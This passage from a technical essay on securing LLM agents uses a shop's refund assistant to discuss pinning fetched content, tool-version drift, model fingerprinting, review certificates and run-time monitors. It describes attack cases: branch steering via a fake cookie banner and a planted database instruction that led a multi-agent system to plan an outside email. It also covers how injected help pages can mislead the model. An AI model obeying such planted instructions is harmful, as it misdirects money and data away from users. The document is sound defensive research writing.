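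If the possible next steps are known, the planner can prepare for each one. For example, a quarantined model can answer yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request, and the plan can create a calendar entry only if the answer is yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to anticipate things like cookie banners without seeing the screen. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark.

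Preparing the branches in advance doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement so that an agent following its plan to dismiss cookie banners would click through to the attacker's site. A policy does little to prevent this, because the same click can log in, delete data or open a harmful page, depending on what is under the cursor. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model, but they also designed attacks against both and expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

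The refund assistant is easier to protect because a refund is a well-defined action, so ordinary code can check its amount and destination on every branch, including one the assistant took because of a false help page.

### Errors in the enforcing code

These protections fail if the code that enforces them is wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a label when a plan skips a branch. A version for the refund assistant would look like this:

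```
eligible = True
blocked = True
if page_allows_return:
    blocked = False
if blocked:
    eligible = False
if eligible:
    issue_refund(order, amount)
```

Suppose the untrusted page allows the return. The interpreter sets `blocked` to False and labels it untrusted. It then skips the line that would change `eligible`, which stays True and trusted, so the policy allows the refund. If the page does not allow the return, `eligible` becomes False and the assistant pays nothing. The page determines the outcome in both cases, even though `eligible` is labelled trusted when the policy allows the refund.

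They also found a leak in the code that restarts a plan after a policy has blocked it. This code sits outside the label tracking. Whether a run fails can reveal one bit of secret data, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

Errors can also arise when one protected agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to an outside address. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in their benchmark. Reviewers of multi-agent systems should look for places where one agent's output becomes another's instructions.

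Some designs rule out such errors in advance. SPA's planning language does not let a plan reassign a variable, so nobody can write the faulty code above in it. Nikolaou and colleagues check every branch of a CaMeL plan before it runs and can enforce rules about order, such as no refund before a confirmed return. Garby and colleagues built an agent program whose label tracking has a computer-checked proof. On the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without policies and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Even with this proof, people must choose the labels and policies, and a mistake in either can let an attack through.

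The refund assistant's most important checks can be much simpler than any of these systems. The code that sets the cap and the destination may be only 20 lines, and a reviewer can read all of it.

### What holds for any help page

Suppose the code lets the assistant pay refunds only to the original payment method, taken from the shop's own records, and caps each refund at $200. The table shows the consequences, which hold whatever a help page or tool reply contains, as long as that code is correct and the assistant has no other way to pay out money.

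| Claim | Guaranteed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund goes to another card or account | Yes | The refund function accepts no destination |
| No single refund exceeds $200 | Yes | Code applies the cap after the model picks an amount |
| Refunds on an order never exceed its price | Only if code keeps a running total | The model can request several refunds |
| Every refund was deserved | No | The model decides from content that may be false |
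| Every customer who is owed a refund gets one | No | A page can lead the model to refuse |
| Every answer is true | No | The model may repeat what a page says |

The two rows marked "Yes" are universal claims. The rule about destinations keeps money from an outsider, but not from a dishonest customer, because the original payment method is that customer's own card. If the order-lookup tool wrongly reports that a parcel came back, the customer can keep the goods and still receive up to $200. The developers could prevent this by having code check the shop's warehouse records before it pays the refund.

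They could also cap total refunds at, say, $30,000 a day. This would reduce the worst possible daily loss from $2 million to $30,000. But an attacker could then use up the daily limit, and honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

Neither the cap nor the destination rule covers what the assistant tells people. A comment on a help page could lead it to send customers to a fake site to "confirm" their card details. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count links that leak data among the dangers of an agent's output. Code could remove every link to a site outside the shop's own, regardless of what the fetched page contained, but the assistant could still tell a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when the real limit is 30.

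## Pinning fetched content and reviewing again when it changes

A cap in ordinary code still holds after a help page changes, but most other findings about the refund assistant depend on the content the reviewer read that day. The developers can keep those findings valid by pinning the content, which means fixing it to one exact version so that the program refuses or reports any change. They then need a plan for reviewing new versions, and the amount of work depends on how often the content changes.

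### How often tools change

In August 2026, Kraishan collected every entry in the public MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a tool server for agents to use (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). The registry held 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had more than one published version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. That is about 21% of the whole registry, but servers with only one version had no changes to measure.

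Kraishan counts a change as silent if a server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes. By this definition, 40.6% of the servers with several versions had changed silently. About nine in ten of these had edited their description, and the count includes harmless rewording. More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their endpoint, the address that receives an agent's calls, to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an installed client gets no notice of a move and cannot distinguish it from a takeover.

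Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done on the day of publication was often out of date that same day.

These figures don't cover tool definitions, which matter most to an agent. A tool's definition consists of its name, description and input schema. The registry has no field for tool definitions, so none of its 72,606 version records contains one, and a server's developers can rewrite every tool without the registry showing any change.

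Kraishan also ran a pattern-based scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers, then hand-checked 42 of its reports from each of seven classes. The table shows the scanner's precision, the share of reports that were correct.

| Reported problem | Precision |
|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 93% |
| Server passes the caller's credentials on to another service | 79% |
| Server open to the network without authentication | 71% |
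| Server fetches addresses without checking them | 71% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 38% |
| Server has broader permissions than it needs | 24% |
| Input can become a command | 17% |

The scanner did well when a single line of code showed the problem and badly when the problem depended on how the program later used a value. A team that rescans every new version could therefore act on a report of an unpinned dependency almost immediately, but should expect about five in six command-injection reports to be false. One person did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

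Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity report. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both. Frequent silent changes give a reviewer an easy way to choose which servers to examine more closely, but they aren't evidence of a flaw.

### What skills bring with them

Skills are harder to pin because few list what they depend on. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills and found that 36.6% relied directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring such dependencies. Only 20.1% included a version number. A name isn't enough to identify a skill either, since 58.7% shared a name with at least one other skill, and skills with the same name usually had different content.

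Dependencies can also bring in further dependencies. Of the skills that depended on anything, 22.4% got packages only through other skills they reused. One, `windows-95-web-designer`, lists three other skills and no packages, but brings in 1,754 packages through those skills. A reviewer who read only its folder would see none of those packages.

Jia and colleagues also searched for text patterns that suggest a skill downloads and runs remote code, though a match alone does not prove harm. They found these patterns in 6,097 skills or their dependencies, and in 64% of those cases the patterns were only in the dependencies.

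### Hashes, lock files, signatures and dated copies

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The refund assistant could use a common hash function, SHA-256, to check the returns policy:

```
page = fetch("returns-policy")
if sha256(page) != reviewed_hash:
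    alert_reviewer(page)
    page = reviewed_copy
```

If somebody edits the page, the assistant keeps using the reviewed copy and alerts the reviewer. The developers should compute the hash from the text the model will read, because the raw page may contain a date or an advertisement that changes on every visit.

A matching hash shows that the content has not changed, but the content may still be unsafe. The hash also covers only the pinned file. If a pinned script downloads a second script, the hash check will not detect changes to the second one unless the developers pin it too.

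A lock file lists the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package a program installs, including packages that other packages need, so two installations a year apart get the same code. A lock file doesn't cover services that the program contacts or files that a package downloads while running. Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers keep similar records of the version and source repository of everything they reuse.

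A digital signature shows who published a file. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. This helps when a server moves to a new host, because someone who took over the name without the key could not sign as the old publisher. But the genuine publisher can sign a harmful update, and so can anyone who steals the key. The reviewer therefore needs the hash to check whether they have seen this version, and can use the signature to help decide whether to trust the source of a new one.

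The simplest way to pin a document is to save a dated copy. The shop saves its help site whenever somebody approves an edit, and the assistant reads only the saved version. The saved text stays the same when the facts change, so if the shop shortens its returns period, the copy is immediately wrong.

Clients can only partly pin a remote tool. Kraishan recommends that they record a server's host and package hashes on first use and tell the user if these later change. The shop could also store a hash of the order-lookup tool's definition. But the shop cannot hash the code itself, which runs on the outside firm's machines, and tools have changed their responses even when their pinned versions stayed the same.

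### The model behind a version name

Many developers use a model through a provider's API and pin it by putting an exact version name in each request, but the provider still controls what runs under that name. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that can occur while an endpoint appears to work normally, including new weights, lower numerical precision, different serving software and different hardware.

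Some providers announce that they will replace one model with another. Together AI, which hosts open models, redirects requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. If it expects a large shift in behaviour, it gives customers two weeks to switch instead of redirecting automatically. Customers who need the original model can run it on a dedicated endpoint. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations* (2026) announced that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to Kimi K2.6 from May 30, at a higher price.

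Other providers return an error for a retired model name, as Baseten's *Model API Deprecation (Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507)* describes. The error interrupts the service, but it prevents an unreviewed model from replacing the retired one unnoticed.

Customers need a test to detect changes that nobody announces. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical one, in which the tester collects answers from two sources and checks whether they could come from the same distribution. The sources can be an API and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API on two dates.

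That approach needs many long answers, which makes frequent checks expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated that running it hourly on one endpoint would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Their method costs 14 cents. It sends the letter "x", requests one token (a word or part of a word), and compares the probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens.

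One study tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, though most were tracked for only part of that time. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of slightly less than one per endpoint per year. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes. Both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, so some of the 37 may have had little effect on users.

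Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints tested report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the returned text. It searches for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, the answer to such a prompt alternates between the two tokens, and even a slight change to the model can make it return the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including Together AI's Mistral redirect.

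Changes can be accidental. The same researchers cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

These tests are weaker as evidence that a provider is cheating. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that it is serving a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only a share of requests. If that share is 1%, a check of 100 requests has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never reaching the substitute.

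A changed fingerprint is enough reason to repeat the evaluation, whatever the provider's motive, because the earlier test results may no longer apply. Developers who need a stricter pin can run an open model themselves and hash its weights file.

### The same call under two versions

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent create a repository, a store for code and its history. The agent has to supply a name but can leave out the privacy setting. A call that leaves it out creates a public repository under version 1.3 and a private one under version 1.4.

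Making new repositories private by default was an improvement, because automated workflows could otherwise expose source code and configuration by accident (SamMorrowDrums, 2026, *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*).

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that an agent can write a call for one version of a tool and have it run on another. An agent reads the definition from version 1.4, learns that repositories are private by default, and leaves the setting out. While the call waits for the user's approval, the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3. The approved call is still valid, but it now creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real releases and a local recorder, so they exposed no actual code. When both versions ran side by side, the result depended on which copy of the server received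 the call.

Calls that set `private: true` explicitly had the same effect under both versions. Developers can therefore avoid this failure by making the agent state every setting that affects security.

They can also attach the version to each pending call and refuse to run it on any other. Kim and Kang tested this on six calls. Three would have stayed private after the switch, and three would have become public. Exact pinning stopped all six. Kim and Kang's system, which checks what each call would do under the new version, completed the three safe calls and blocked the others, but it needs a hand-reviewed profile of each tool. Four such profiles covered 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the system referred the other three to a person.

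Comparing definitions would have revealed GitHub's change, since the new default also appears in the schema, but it would not have revealed a change in DBHub, a database server. Version 0.22.2 accepted a call that could change data even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call, but the relevant definition was identical in both. To notice a change like this, the developers have to pin the package as well as the definition.

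### The cost of asking again

Many agents ask the user to approve a tool before its first use. They could ask again every time the tool's definition changes, but this might tire the user.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) counts how many new approvals different rules would require across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. The table covers tools that existed both before and after an update. The releases also added 907 tools, which need approval under any rule.

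| Rule | Asks again when | New approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Anything in it changes | 2,004 |
| Pin the input schema | The schema changes | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The schema may allow the agent something new | 645 |
| Check compatibility | An old call may no longer be valid | 617 |

Pinning the whole definition required about 51 approvals per server, compared with about 17 under SchemaCaps. Of the 2,004 requests, 807 concerned only a new description or title. Reviewing these changes can still be useful, because a new description can carry a prompt injection.

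Compatibility checks, a common way to judge updates to ordinary software, suit agents poorly. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, added an argument that lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check. But a safety rule written for one shell may fail in another. Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible changes, 412 of which allowed some new input. By their hand-checked count, at least 76 gave the agent a new or wider choice over something important, such as where to send data.

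SchemaCaps compares the inputs that the old and new schemas accept. If the new schema only narrows the accepted inputs, the approval remains valid. If it adds an argument, accepts more values or changes a default, the client suspends the tool and asks the user. The client also asks when it cannot determine how the accepted inputs differ. In the study, it asked about all 412 widening changes, but made 28 more requests than the compatibility check.

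The rule doesn't examine descriptions, so it misses hostile text there. It also misses any change in behaviour that leaves the schema unchanged, as in the DBHub case. A server's owner could combine a harmful change with a narrower schema, and SchemaCaps would let it through, although a strict pin would catch it. In an artificial test, an earlier version of the rule failed to flag 27 of 330 widening changes. The corrected version missed none of them, but it flagged 123 of 270 changes that gave the agent nothing new.

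The researchers acknowledge that 645 requests could still lead people to approve without reading. They also surveyed eight clients, development kits and scanners, and could determine how six of them behaved. None of the six prompted for approval again when a tool's schema widened, so an organisation that wants this protection probably has to build it.

### When to review again

A team that watches many tools might recheck the ones that have changed most in the past. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this idea on 89 days of public MCP registry records from April to July 2026. It looked promising at first, since three quarters of the servers never changed and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes.

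Bharti ranked the servers by how often their descriptions had changed early in the period, then checked how many later changes a reviewer would catch by rechecking the top 5%. The reviewer would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed, and about 10% once new servers were included. Only 5% of servers had changed their descriptions earlier, so the ranking could not distinguish among the rest. About half of the later changes were on servers that had joined after the ranking.

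Bharti instead recommends a new check whenever a description's hash changes, along with a regular check of every entry. Across the registry's roughly 19,000 servers, the hash rule would trigger about 39 checks a day. Checking every entry would add about 2,700 a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. These figures cover only the registry's descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters. Bharti did not observe the tool definitions that agents read, which may change at a different rate.

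The study also shows how a daily rate can mislead. On a typical day, about 1.47% of servers changed something in their entry. If each day's changes fell on a random set of servers, the share changed after 30 days would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36
```

The measured share of servers that changed was only 12%, because the same ones kept changing. Reviewers should use this share to estimate how many old findings may be out of date, but count every change when planning staff time.

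Bharti's own scanner had 18,543 stored verdicts, and 747 of them applied to descriptions that were no longer published. Only 13 of those 747 verdicts had expired. About half of the 747 were already out of date when the scanner produced them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. The refund assistant should therefore compute each hash from the content it has just received rather than from a separate scanner's copy.

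The shop has few enough sources to set a rule for each one:

| Fetched content | What to pin | What prompts a new review | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The permitted range, $0 to $100, in code | A request to widen the range | The value within the range |
| Help pages | A dated copy and hash of each page | Any new hash | The shop's real policy |
| Order-lookup definition | Its hash and the server's host | Any difference; the assistant stops using the tool until then | The outside firm's code |
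| Order-lookup replies | The schema only | A rise in rejected replies | Every value and any free text |
| Model | The exact version name | A notice from the provider or a changed fingerprint | Weights and settings, if a provider runs it |

The amount of review should match the change. If someone corrects a spelling on a help page, a reviewer can compare the two versions in a minute. If someone rewrites the returns policy, the reviewer needs to rerun the tests that use that page. If the model changes, the reviewer has to repeat the whole evaluation.

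### Fresh content or reviewed content

Every pin delays when the program sees a change in the world. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 90 days to 30, half of all requests involve the returns page, and the review takes a day. The assistant will handle about 5,000 requests under the old policy. Without the pin, it would use the new policy at once, but it would also act immediately on a mistaken edit or a hostile comment.

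Faster reviews reduce this drawback. The shop could approve small edits within minutes and save the full tests for pages that affect refunds. It could also remove customer comments from the copy that the assistant reads, so that only staff edits need review.

Pinning software also keeps its faults. A team that pinned DBHub at version 0.22.2 would have kept a read-only mode that allowed changes to the data, and a team that stayed on version 1.3 of GitHub's server would have kept public repositories as the default. Somebody therefore has to watch for security fixes to pinned software and review those fixes first.

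Pinning doesn't work for content that has to be up to date. An assistant that quotes prices needs current ones, and a security program has to detect new attacks, which is why CrowdStrike sends out its detection rules as data. The refund assistant's order-lookup tool also has to return live results, since a saved reply can't show whether a parcel came back this morning.

In these cases, developers can pin everything around the live value, including the code that reads it and its source, format and permitted range. A shop that fetches live prices could hold any price that has moved more than 30% since the previous day until a person confirms it. This would stop a misplaced decimal point, but it would also delay a half-price sale, and a wrong price within that limit would still get through.

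## Stating what the review certifies, and for how long

Pinning lets the shop see that something has changed, but not which of the reviewer's findings the change affects. To work that out, the shop needs a record of what each finding depends on. The reviewer can provide one by writing the findings as if-then statements.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A finding in this form has an assumption A about the external state and a guarantee G about the system's behaviour. In the notation B = f(a, x, e), it reads:

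```
for every input x and every external state e:
    if e meets A, then f(a, x, e) meets G
```

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones developed a version of it for programs that run at the same time and can change each other's data. The reviewer faces a very similar problem with external state.

The reviewer can establish such a statement on the day of the review, and it stays true as long as the artifact stays the same. Later events can only change whether A holds, so a person or program has to check A while the system runs, and the finding should name who or what does this.

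Universal claims need no such assumption. Other claims can rest on an assumption so strong that the finding is worthless. For example, "The assistant pays no wrong refunds as long as nothing it reads misleads it" is close to true by definition, and nobody can check the condition. A reviewer should accept an assumption only if a test can show whether it holds.

One component can assume what another guarantees. Suppose the program that publishes the configuration file rejects any refund limit outside $0 to $100. The assistant's code assumes a limit in that range, so together they ensure that no refund exceeds $100, whatever a developer types. Both programs must use the same definition, though, and CrowdStrike's validator and sensor did not.

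Problems also arise when two components rely on each other. Suppose a review finds that the assistant never refunds an order twice if the payment records list every earlier refund, and that the records list every earlier refund if the assistant reports each one it pays. These findings support each other only if the records start out correct and the assistant reports each refund before it handles the next request. The records are then correct before the first refund, so the assistant handles it properly and the records are still correct before the second, and so on. If the assistant reports its refunds once a night, a customer who asks twice in one afternoon can receive the money twice. The same can happen if a member of staff pays a refund by hand and doesn't record it.

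### A certificate for the refund assistant

Suppose the developers cap each refund at $200 and allow refunds only to the payment method in the shop's records. The code also blocks every refund until the order-lookup tool reports the parcel as returned, and the publishing program checks the limit as described above. The reviewer could then write the following certificate.

The reviewed artifact consists of the assistant's code, prompt and tool list, with SHA-256 hash 7c1e…b09d. An outside provider runs the model under an exact version name, and the reviewer recorded the model's fingerprint on November 13, 2026.

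| External input | Contract | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | A number from 0 to 100, in dollars | The shop's developers |
| Help pages | Approved copies that match their recorded hashes | The shop's content editor |
| Order-lookup definition | Matches its recorded hash | The outside firm |
| Order-lookup replies | Match the schema; "returned" means that the parcel has arrived | The outside firm |
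| Payment records | Show the method the customer used | The shop's accounts team |

| Claim | Kind | What it relies on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes to the payment method in the shop's records | Universal | The refund function, which accepts no destination | A new artifact hash |
| No single refund exceeds $200 | Universal | The cap in the code | A new artifact hash |
| No single refund exceeds $100 | Conditional | The publishing program, which the developers maintain, checks every new limit | A new artifact hash, or a limit outside the range |
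| No refund precedes the parcel's return | Conditional | The warehouse manager compares 50 reported returns with the shelves each week | A new artifact hash, or a reported return that never arrived |
| At most about 1% of requests end in a wrong refund | Statistical, 95% bound | 300 requests drawn at random from October 2026, run on November 9–13 with that week's help pages and saved tool replies; no failures | A change to the artifact, the model or any input that affects refunds |

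The review did not examine the outside firm's code, the provider's servers, whether the assistant's answers to policy questions were true, text written to deceive the model, or the total the assistant could pay out in a day.

**Latest end date for all claims:** May 13, 2027.

Each claim expires separately, so one change need not cancel the whole review. If the provider replaces the model, the shop loses only the statistical claim, because the other four depend on ordinary code and on checks outside the model.

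The first claim is deliberately narrow. "Every refund goes back to the customer" would be a conditional claim, because it assumes the payment records are right.

The checks have limits too. A random sample of 50 reported returns would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one false return if 10% were false, but only about a 39% chance if 1% were. At that lower rate, the warehouse manager could easily miss the problem for a week or two.

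The claim has an end date because an event can end it only if somebody notices the event, and the fingerprint test may miss a change to the model. The six-month period is a judgement, and a shop that rewrites its policies every month should choose a shorter one.

### Why "reviewed and safe" fails

Suppose the reviewer had written only "reviewed and safe". In January, the outside firm starts reporting a parcel as returned when the customer prints the postage label. The tool's description and schema stay the same, so the hash check detects no change, and the assistant begins paying customers who still have their goods.

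"Reviewed and safe" is now false, and nobody has a reason to check it again. With the full certificate, the warehouse manager would probably find the mismatch at the next weekly check. The shop would then know that it could no longer rely on the fourth and fifth claims, but that the limits on amount and destination still held. It would still have lost several days of refunds, because the check comes after the payment.

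### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers face a similar problem with data files they fill in after a regulator approves the software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls the contents of these files parameter data items. The files calibrate equipment, record which sensors an aircraft has, or switch functions on and off.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies behind the standard, published the informational paper *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* in 2020. The paper gives the example of an engine controller that measures air pressure. Sensor errors can make the engine flame out, so the factory calibrates each sensor and loads a table of corrections into the controller. Hundreds or thousands of tables are possible, so nobody could create and check them all in advance. Instead, the software requirements fix the table's size and the range of its values,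 and the developers test the code with one or a few sample tables. The factory checks each real table during the product's acceptance test.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a named checker. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that DO-178C lets developers verify a file separately from the code only if they show that the code can handle values within the stated limits and is robust against files with an invalid structure or attributes. The second requirement covers what happens when the assumption fails.

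The file then needs its own verification. According to a 2022 paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software on the standard's two objectives for these files, someone must show that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others, and that the file contains nothing the requirements don't define. For the three most critical levels of software, they must also show that the verification covered every element.

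The 2020 paper describes a flight control system that uses measurements from the individual aircraft. The code typically checks that the data is valid, but a range check alone would not be enough, because a wrong number within the valid range could still affect safety. The system's manufacturer typically generates the data file, and the aircraft manufacturer is responsible for verifying it.

The regulator also examines how the manufacturer will check later files. The software plans must describe these checks, and the manufacturer needs an approved process for them. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for engineers at the US aviation regulator, tells them to confirm that developers can determine when a data change requires them to verify the code again.

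This scheme would work well for the refund limit but not for the help pages, because nobody can specify a structure and a range of values that exclude misleading English.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for changes that a manufacturer makes to a device's own AI software. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts the agency recommends: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

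A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update its software after approval without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), sets out when a modification still requires one.

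The FDA reviews the method for testing an update before the update exists. Similarly, the refund assistant's certificate could let the developers approve a new returns policy themselves if the assistant handles 300 newly drawn requests without a wrong refund, but require them to return to the reviewer before they change the model.

This works because the manufacturer controls the update and can test it before release. It would work less well if an outside firm changed the data a device reads, because the manufacturer might learn of the change only after it took effect.

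### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before they release it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

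Under the AI Act's general definition, as given by Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Planned changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

These rules are hard to apply to configuration changes. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company buys a system that ranks job applicants, then uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data. Schnurr leaves open whether this counts as a substantial modification and asks for official guidance.

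Another of Schnurr's examples is closer to the problem of fetched content. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as substantial. But the second system may receive scores outside the range its vendor validated it for, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

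Monitoring is more likely to find this than a rule about modifications. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. They must include their monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

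The European Commission's *Article 44* also limits certificates to five years for AI in regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and four years for sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III). An outside assessor can extend them after a re-assessment. But providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves and have no certificate to renew.

In 2026, the European Union's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the definition of high-risk systems, their technical requirements and the main duties of providers. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The regulation did not postpone the parts of the Act that contain Articles 43 and 72, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applicable since August 2, 2026 for many Annex I systems. The duty probably has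 little practical effect yet, because providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until 2027 or 2028. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

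| | DO-178C | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change without a full new review | Values in a parameter file | The device's AI software, in the ways listed | The system, in ways the provider planned and assessed |
| Required before release | Tests of the code across the permitted values and against invalid files; a process for checking later files | A plan with the changes, test methods and likely impact | A conformity assessment, a record of planned changes and a monitoring plan |
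| Required after release | The manufacturer verifies each new file | The manufacturer follows the plan for each update | The provider monitors performance for the system's lifetime |
| What can require a new review | A data change that affects the verification of the code | A change outside the plan | A substantial modification |

### Who has to check the conditions

A reviewer can honestly offer only a limited certificate, because they have seen the external state on one day and a certificate with no conditions implies knowledge of every later day. Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, could not cover rules that nobody had written yet. By the same reasoning, DO-178C separates approving the code from checking later values.

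The argument against conditions is that they can shift the checking to people who cannot do it. The refund assistant's customers can't see the configuration file or visit the warehouse. A small shop that bought the assistant from a supplier might not be able to check the order-lookup firm's records either. If something goes wrong, the supplier can point to a condition the shop failed to meet.

Schnurr explains how limited assessments can shift the burden to customers, but does not oppose them. Providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that covers many possible settings does more work before release. If it covers only a few, a customer who chooses another setting may have made a substantial modification, and the Act then treats that customer as the system's new provider, with all of a provider's duties. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported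 the series that includes Schnurr's paper, but this point does not obviously favour large vendors.

Both arguments are sound, but the second is an objection to badly assigned conditions. Removing the conditions from the certificate would not make the order-lookup tool more accurate, and the shop would no longer know what to check. The better remedy is to restrict who can be given a condition. In aviation, an operator may treat a parameter file as user-modifiable only if changes to it cannot harm safety, the crew's workload or certain other functions. Under the amended AI Act, a firm that supplies a tool for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so a provider that relies on one may have to do all the checking itself.

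For the refund assistant, the reviewer should give conditions only to people who have agreed to check them and have the access to do so. If nobody can check a condition, it belongs under "not examined". Developers can also remove some conditions. For example, they could move the $0 to $100 check from the publishing program into the assistant and make the assistant refuse refunds when the limit is outside that range. The $100 maximum would then be a universal claim, and it would hold without any check outside the artifact.

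## Checking behaviour at run time

Several claims in the refund assistant's certificate hold only if someone keeps checking their conditions after release. A run-time monitor can do some of this checking. It watches a running system and can block, alter or report its actions. Unlike the reviewer, a monitor works with the content that actually arrives. But it observes only one run, up to the present moment, which limits the requirements it can enforce.

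### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program's steps, and can only halt the program before a forbidden one, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event. A run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation. "No refund exceeds $200" is a safety property because a run violates it when the assistant pays $201.

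Schneider describes these monitors as state machines. His example prevents a program from sending messages once it has read a file, and needs only two states. The refund assistant's monitor could keep one of three states for each order:

```
waiting    → returned    when the order-lookup tool reports the parcel as returned
returned   → refunded    when the assistant pays a refund
```

The monitor blocks a refund unless the order is in the "returned" state. This prevents second refunds and refunds before a reported return. Developers can write and review other rules separately, because several monitors running together enforce all their rules.

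"Every customer gets an answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a run has definitely broken the rule once a customer has waited 60 seconds without an answer. Without the deadline, the rule becomes "every customer eventually gets an answer", which is not a safety property. A customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect a definite violation.

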